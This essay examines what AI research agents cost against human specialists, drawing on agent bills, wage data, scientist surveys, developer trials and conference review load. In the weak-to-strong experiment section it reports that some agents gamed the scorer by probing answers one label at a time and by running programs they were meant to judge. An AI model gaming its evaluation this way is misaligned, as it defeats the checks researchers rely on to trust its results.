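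Undetected errors can cost more than failures, because other people build on them. Suppose one attempt in 20 gives a wrong result that passes the expert's check, and each one leads the laboratory to waste $20,000 on follow-up work. This adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every attempt and raises the break-even chance to 11.25%. If 8.75% of attempts give a good result and 5% give a bad one that passes, 36% of the accepted results are wrong. Specialists make undetected mistakes too, but someone who checks a dozen attempts for each good one has many more chances to let a bad one through.

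### What a specialist costs

The official US job category closest to AI researcher is "computer and information research scientists". The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 40,300 such jobs in 2024 and put the median wage at $140,910 a year. O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages* lists the median as $67.74 an hour. The lowest-paid tenth of workers earn $38.78 or less, and the highest-paid tenth earn $111.60 or more. WageDex, a private site that republishes the official figures, puts the median for May 2025 at $140,300 a year.

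Besides wages, employers pay for benefits such as paid leave, which made up 31.5% of what private employers spent on full-time workers in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). If wages are the other 68.5%, a specialist on the median wage costs about $99 an hour, which is why the example uses $100. Offices, equipment and managers would add to that cost.

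Pay varies a lot between employers. The averages in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and the third column assumes the same share of benefits everywhere.

| Employer | Average hourly wage | With benefits | Break-even chance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | $46.10 | $67 | 10.6% |
| Scientific research and development firms | $81.87 | $120 | 8.1% |
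| Software publishers | $104.49 | $153 | 7.5% |
| Web search and other information services | $138.07 | $202 | 6.9% |

A search company pays its researchers three times as much as a university does, but the break-even chance differs by less than four percentage points. Higher pay makes delegation only slightly more attractive because it also raises the cost of having specialists check the agent's work.

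### The bills for the shadow evaluations

The shadow evaluations, in which researchers graded agents' attempts at their own unpublished questions, cost about as much per attempt as the example assumes. Kirgis and colleagues report that the Personas agent used $1,130 of its $3,000 model budget and $392 of computing, for a total of $1,522. The TabPFN agent used $1,235 of its model budget and $69 of computing, for a total of $1,304. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole $3,000 budget. Together, the three runs cost more than $5,800 and produced no acceptable paper, so the formula gives no price. This total excludes two pilot runs, whose papers were too poor to send to the graders.

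People's time probably cost more than the agents did. Grading alone takes an expert days, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Thirty hours at $100 an hour would be $3,000 per paper, about twice the cost of a run. The team also spent a hundred hours reading logs, worth about $10,000 at the same rate, but that was to study the agents, and somebody who only wanted the paper could skip it.

The twelve collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of success. If each attempt costs the average bill of the two main runs plus 20 hours of expert time, that forecast implies about $11,400 per accepted paper, far less than a specialist's would cost. Two collaborators gave 10% or less, which implies at least $34,000, and one gave 95%, which implies about $3,600. The implied costs differ almost tenfold, although all the collaborators knew the budget.

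Three failures are too few to settle who was right. If the true chance of success were 8.75%, three attempts would all fail 76% of the time. It would take 33 failures in a row to make a rate that high implausible by the usual 5% standard. Those attempts would cost about $47,000 in agent bills alone, and each paper would take several days of an expert's time. This is probably the main reason nobody has a good estimate of *p* for open-ended research. The break-even chance for these projects may also be lower than 8.75%, since the original research took months and used far more computing than the agents did.

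### Nine agents and two researchers

The best-documented comparison between agents and paid researchers is the weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic cites in its essay on AI building itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe it in detail. A small, weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels, many of which are wrong. The score is

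share of gap recovered = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

In a hypothetical case, the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A score of 0.23 would then mean the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean it is right 79.4% of the time.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The two researchers reached a score of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days and sharing their findings and code. These agents cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 for each of their 800 hours of work.

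The agents cost $18,000, probably more than the human work. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours, worth $11,200 at $100 an hour. The agents produced a much better result for somewhat more money. A fairer comparison would give the researchers the remaining $6,800, enough for another 68 hours, or a few more months. The researchers also spent their week only tuning known methods, which is a weak baseline for an open research problem, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

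The $18,000 also leaves out much of the researchers' own work. They had built three sets of test data, tried to remove patterns that an agent could exploit, and written the scoring system. They had also run many trials to learn how to manage the agents, and found, for instance, that a fixed workflow made them perform worse. Finally, they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human baseline, a score of at most about 0.69. A few lines of human guidance therefore accounted for a large part of the result.

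People also had to check the agents' work for cheating. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which label was correct. On a coding task where the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. The researchers disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have.

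The agents' methods only partly carried over to new settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, one of their methods gained half a point, which could easily be noise.

Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues' technical account identifies it as a different method, which had scored 0.78. The method compares the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's own predictions before training, estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong, corrects those labels and trains the strong model on the result. On the commercial data, the strong model's predictions gave too weak a signal to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues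 suspect that they asked for those predictions in too simple a way, so the failure may not be due to the method itself.

The $18,000 therefore bought a method that works on small models, which was a reasonable price if that was the goal. It had not produced a usable method for improving Sonnet 4, and the cost of trying was still rising.

### Four dollars an hour against $150

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and the pay of their human researchers at $150 an hour. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. People also proposed methods for seven of these faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours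 of searching.

The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault and saw the score of each one, so luck inflated their best scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat their results as a direct comparison of the two groups. But the agents' leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, so luck does not explain the improvement.

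The $4 covers only the use of the model, not the half hour or so that each method trained on an expensive H200 processor. Wen and colleagues report $22 an hour, including computing. Their set-up was different, but the gap suggests how much the $4 may leave out. The omission would be larger in other fields. In the protein-binder study, for example, Anthropic let an agent use up to 2,500 processor-hours per target, worth about $10,000.

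Hourly rates are misleading because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, so total bills are a better comparison. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 that a researcher earned for eight hours. Even if computing tripled the agents' bill, that would be a low price for a method that passes an unseen test. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, so the agents needed little expert checking. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who warn that people may let an automated researcher's errors through when the work is hard to supervise.

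### A compiler for $20,000

Agents have their clearest cost advantage in large engineering projects. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch at Anthropic, without internet access, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

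At $100 an hour, $20,000 pays for 200 hours of a specialist's time, and the specialist would have to write 500 lines of working code an hour to match the agents. Carlini says the bill was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, which is easy to believe.

The bill does not include Carlini's own time, and he does not say how many hours he worked. He spent most of his effort on the agents' tests and feedback, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He also had to step in when all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel and kept overwriting each other's repairs. He had GCC, an established free compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. Even if Carlini had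 worked full time for both weeks, the project would have cost only about $28,000.

He had also given the same project to earlier Claude models. Most of them could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could not handle any large program. The $20,000 covers only the attempt that worked, so a company that had started a year earlier would have paid for the failed attempts as well.

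It is less clear whether the compiler is usable. The programs it produces are slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. It needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own versions of two other tools were still unreliable. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features kept breaking old ones. Since GCC is free and better, nobody would pay $20,000 for this compiler as a product. It is good evidence of what engineering work costs when the specification is clear, the tests are excellent and a finished example exists to compare against, but research seldom offers all three. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design becomes more important when AI automates the implementation.

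### A chemist's half hour

The break-even chance is higher for short tasks. The chemical analysis that Claude finished in under 25 minutes usually takes a chemist 30 to 60 minutes, which costs $50 to $100 at $100 an hour. Anthropic does not give a price for Claude's work, but even if it were free, somebody would have to check it. If checking takes ten minutes, that is a sixth to a third of the chemist's time, so the break-even chance is 17% to 33%, compared with 8.75% for the ten-week project.

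Claude can probably do much better than that on routine samples. If it were right 90% of the time, a usable analysis would cost about $19 of the chemist's time, so using it would save money. But the test covered only one compound, so it provides very little evidence about the error rate. Anthropic also reports that Claude initially misread a follow-up measurement, concluding that four peaks had disappeared when only two had, before correcting itself. A chemist who knew about this might check more carefully, which would reduce the saving, and repeating the whole analysis would eliminate it.

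For some steps, there was little to save. The laboratory recorded two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum, which cost about $3, less than a ten-minute check. Claude's running time matters little here because a chemist can do something else while it works, so it is more useful to compare the minutes of attention that each method requires.

Claude also spent part of its time working out an undocumented file format and wrote code to read such files. The laboratory would pay for this work only once, so later samples should cost less.

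### Spending in 2026

Spending per task varied widely in 2026, even between agents doing the same work. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published findings. Its score, out of 100, balances how many of the true findings an agent recovers against how many of its claims are right. Codex running GPT-5 cost $2.21 in total and scored 41.9, while Claude Code cost $12.67 and scored 46.7. Codex was cheaper mainly because it took fewer steps and used fewer tokens. When a third agent, OpenHands, was switched from the older model o4-mini to GPT-5, its cost rose by 21% and its score by about 19%, so its score per dollar stayed almost the same.

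The larger projects of the year make a rough comparison possible:

| Published in 2026 | Project | Reported bill | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | C compiler | Just under $20,000 | About $4 per agent, if all 16 ran without a break |
| April | Weak-to-strong training | About $18,000, with computing | $22 per agent |
| July | TabPFN question, Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,235, model only | About $9, helper agents included |
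| July | TabPFN question, GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000, model only | About $60, helper agents included |
| August | Faults in language models | No total given | About $4 per agent, model only |
| September | Navier–Stokes | Several million dollars | A few dollars per agent, if all 10,000 ran throughout |

An agent cost about the same per hour in September as in February, at a few dollars. Total costs rose because people ran many more agents at once. The models had improved a great deal, so a dollar probably bought more research in September than in February. But the projects used different models and counted different things, so their bills do not show how the price of a token changed.

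The two runs on the TabPFN question are the closest to a fair comparison, because the task and the budget were the same. The GPT-5.6 Sol run, on a setting that uses several agents together, cost almost two and a half times as much as the Claude Opus 4.8 run and took about a third of the time, and its paper had many of the same faults. How much reasoning a model does and how many other agents it starts can easily affect the bill more than a change in token price does. For example, if the price per token halves but an agent uses three times as many tokens, the bill rises by half.

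An agent that costs several million dollars can still be a better choice than a specialist who is very unlikely to solve the problem. At $100 an hour, $3 million pays one specialist for about 14 years, and mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the Navier–Stokes problem without solving it.

For ordinary projects, cheaper models would have a limited effect. In the ten-week example, halving the cost of the agent and its computing would lower the break-even chance from 8.75% to 6.9%. If both were free, it would still be 5%, because the expert would have to spend 20 hours on every attempt.

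## Expert checking and the demand for researchers

If a laboratory responds to cheap agents by running many more attempts, it could need more expert time in total, even though each result takes less. Whether AI lowers the demand for researchers depends on whether the expert time saved on each result exceeds the time added by the extra attempts.

### Fast steps and slow ones

By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the time saved on the whole project. Suppose AI does 60% of a project ten times faster. The overall speed-up is then 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10), or about 2.2, so a hundred-day project takes 46 days. Even if that 60% took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5.

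The specialist's job changes as well. The 40 days that AI cannot shorten now make up 87% of the project, up from 40%. If the specialist spends those days choosing experiments and judging results, the laboratory will value these skills much more, and programming less, when it next hires.

The laboratory needs fewer working days overall only if its number of projects grows by less than a factor of 2.2. If lower costs lead it to take on three times as many projects, it needs 138 days of work for every 100 it needed before. A testing laboratory with a fixed list of samples would probably employ fewer people, while a group with more good questions than its staff can study might employ more.

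The formula also assumes that the slow part stays the same length, which is optimistic. If someone has to spend ten extra days checking the AI's work, the project takes 56 days and the speed-up falls to 1.8.

Making ideas easier to generate can also make judgement more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and one in ten plausible hypotheses is right. If it picks at random, it will make about two discoveries a year, whether it has 20 hypotheses to choose from or 2,000. An expert who can pick hypotheses with a one-in-five chance of being right would double that, but only if there are enough hypotheses to choose from.

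### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

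Saving seven hours a week is useful, but it is much less than in the example above. If a 40-hour week's work now takes 33 hours, the speed-up is 1.2, which is what the formula gives when about a fifth of the work goes ten times faster. Among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking time hasn't already been subtracted from the seven hours, someone who spends more than a quarter of them checking gains at most five and a quarter hours.

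Self-reports like these are good evidence of which tasks people give to AI and what they feel slows them down, but much weaker evidence of how much time AI saves, because nobody observes how long the same task would have taken without it. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

The growing backlog is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory loses nothing by ignoring bad ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the survey did not examine the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which fits the narrowing of topics that Bisht and colleagues describe.

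For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists analysed records of 207,000 research sessions, which don't depend on anyone's memory. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that data analysis accounted for 34% of use in the Claude chatbot and 48% in Claude Code. In an accompanying survey, 528 researchers rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important tasks, but researchers used Claude relatively little for either, and hardly at all for physical work.

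The economists also modelled scenarios, rather than forecasts, of how this might affect research output. With AI's present abilities, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI did every step that isn't physical, that output would rise by a factor of 15 or 16 at most. By the simple formula, a ceiling of 16 would mean that only about 6% of the work still went at its old speed. A chemist who spends half of each project at the bench could at most double their output.

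### What trials have measured

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the developers had believed AI was speeding them up.

The result is now dated, since the tools are nearly two years old. Even at the time, METR (2025) was concerned that people would take it to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. The result is still a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings, because these developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

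METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the trial's design. The estimates come from METR (2026).

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
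| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are consistent with no effect, but both are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

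This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI makes no difference to eight of a developer's ten tasks and cuts each of the other two from 20 hours to two. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will show that AI saves no time, when it saves 36 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

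METR ran a pilot in November 2026 with a fixed task and two Claude models. The pilot avoids the refusals because everybody gets an AI, but it can't show how much faster people are with either model than with no AI.

Another approach is to work backwards from output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output at Anthropic. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful given how long-winded AI systems' proofs are. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

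METR later saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports the best trial with scientists. Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code. After six months, these 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

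Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so the extra projects may still become papers, or they may join the backlog. Free access raised the use of AI for analysis only modestly, to 42% of the scientists who received it, compared with 35% of the control group. An increase of 14% in projects is a fairly large effect for such a small difference in use. The gap in use was widest for robustness checks (39% against 28%), in which a researcher repeats an analysis under different assumptions, so agents were helping with some of the checking too.

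Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to use agents. They produced more research than researchers who had not, and an automated grader gave their work higher marks. This may be because productive researchers are quicker to try new tools. Without the trial, though, the results would have looked like strong evidence that agents help researchers produce more papers.

### Checking in mathematics, computing and biology

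Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce but not easy to test. This gap is smallest in mathematics, where a proof checker can establish that an argument is correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia checks proofs written in ordinary language. One part writes a proof, and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. Aletheia solved six of the ten First Proof problems in the week allowed.

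People still have to absorb the results. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects AI to produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

Computing researchers can often test an idea entirely on a computer, but large simulations and training runs cost money, and poor data makes a test less reliable. Someone also has to notice when a test measures the wrong thing, as happened with the broken scorer in the small-language-model project.

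Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biology is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are right, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A laboratory that tests them all gets 80 true positives and 90 false ones, so a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. Repeating the experiment on those 170 leaves 64 right hypotheses and nine wrong ones, after 1,170 experiments in total. That is about 18 experiments for each right answer, compared with one run of a proof checker for each proof, and the laboratory has still missed 36 of the original 100.

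Google DeepMind's essay has two good examples of how ideas and tests complement each other. In one, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and colleagues spent nearly ten years working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's unpublished one first. Starting with that list would have saved the team years, but Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because the team had already done the experiments.

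In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert, because if two of the five drugs were effective and the five had been divided at random, both would have been on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time. The result does show that an expert's judgment can be less reliable than a good test.

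Automated laboratories could make such tests cheaper, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of them. But the laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots also can't make cells grow faster.

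### More papers than reviewers

Researchers usually review a result before others rely on it, and AI has made this review a bottleneck even in fields where checking takes little effort. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members, compared with eight at the old volume.

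The STOC committee reasons in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Submissions have also grown at other conferences, rising at ICLR from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

The committee adopted five rules as an experiment:

- Each author may appear on at most five papers.
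- Authors give their names. Earlier submissions were anonymous.
- All submissions are public.
- An author must explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but they have to disclose it.

Publishing the submissions lets reviewers give a paper to a language model without breaking confidentiality. STOC's call for papers also requires every listed author to be human.

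The video requirement is the most interesting rule. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the speaker visible, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. At that length, 1,665 videos would run for 555 to 830 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch them. The rule moves some of the checking from reviewers to authors, and making the video takes little effort for anyone who understands their own paper.

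The rules can't be judged until the committee announces its decisions in February 2027. The limit of five papers did not keep the volume down much, and at least one author submitted all five. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and possibly many more without new rules. A list of titles is not enough to determine how much of the growth is due to AI, though AI probably contributed substantially.

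STOC's rules also show why proof checkers may not remove the need for experts. The committee may reject a theorem that is correct, new and formally verified if no author can explain it.

### Hiring and junior researchers

Hours saved and projects started don't measure the number of jobs. The scientists in the survey mostly used the time they saved for more research, but a university could respond to the same saving by leaving a post unfilled. Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to worry that institutions will spend their budgets on tokens instead of staff.

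A laboratory that replaced a junior researcher with agents would quickly run short of people to check the agents' work. At $67 an hour including benefits, a university researcher costs about $134,000 for a 2,000-hour year. That would pay for about 45 agent projects at $3,000 each, the model budget in the shadow evaluations. But if each project took 20 hours of expert time, the 45 would need 900 hours from a senior colleague, or nearly half a working year.

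It would also lose somebody who might have learned to do that checking. Google DeepMind warns that agents could de-skill new scientists before they have developed the judgement to use agents well, and suggests periods of training without them. A single laboratory has little reason to provide this training, because it can hire people whom other laboratories have trained. If many laboratories skip the training for this reason, the shortage of researchers who can check the work will appear only years later, when today's senior researchers retire.

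### Complements, substitutes and institutions

Some economists see experts and AI as complements, meaning that better AI makes an expert's time more valuable. Scientists' use of ChatGPT offers some support for this view. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

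Current models also fall short of good employees on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its own staff.

Both findings describe the models of 2026 and could be out of date in a year. The scientists in Liao and colleagues' study also sent no follow-up after two thirds of their requests, perhaps because the answers were already good enough. Experts can also complement the models while their numbers fall. In the example at the start of this section, the remaining expert work becomes more valuable, but the laboratory needs fewer people unless it more than doubles its projects.

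The opposing view is that experts will be needed only until AI can do the checking. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems learned within a few months to formalise their own research-level proofs. Models also continue to improve quickly on tasks that can be checked automatically. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks.

Yet in the same evaluation METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, a field with far more automatic checks than most. Codreanu expects science to need people for clinical tests, replication and expert judgement, at least in the short and medium term. That is a fairly safe expectation for clinical tests and replication, but less so for judgement, as Peltz's two drugs suggest. AI might choose what to test while people run the tests, in which case laboratories would need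 more technicians and fewer senior scientists. People who hold the complement view do not usually consider this possibility.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential seriously but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on advances in capability. Anthropic's trial fits this view well, since the scientists started more projects but had not yet submitted more papers. STOC fits it too, since authors doubled their output in a year and the number of reviewers could not keep up. Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. STOC's committee has tried to provide both stability and reform by keeping peer review and rewriting its rules.

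Institutions can also change faster than this view suggests. STOC adopted its new rules within one annual cycle, and the share of social scientists in Anthropic's surveys who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. A company that owns the model, the computers and the research question has even less to wait for. OpenAI went from a rumour to a proof about Navier–Stokes in under four days. A drug company can't move that quickly, because patients have to take a drug for months before anyone knows whether it works.
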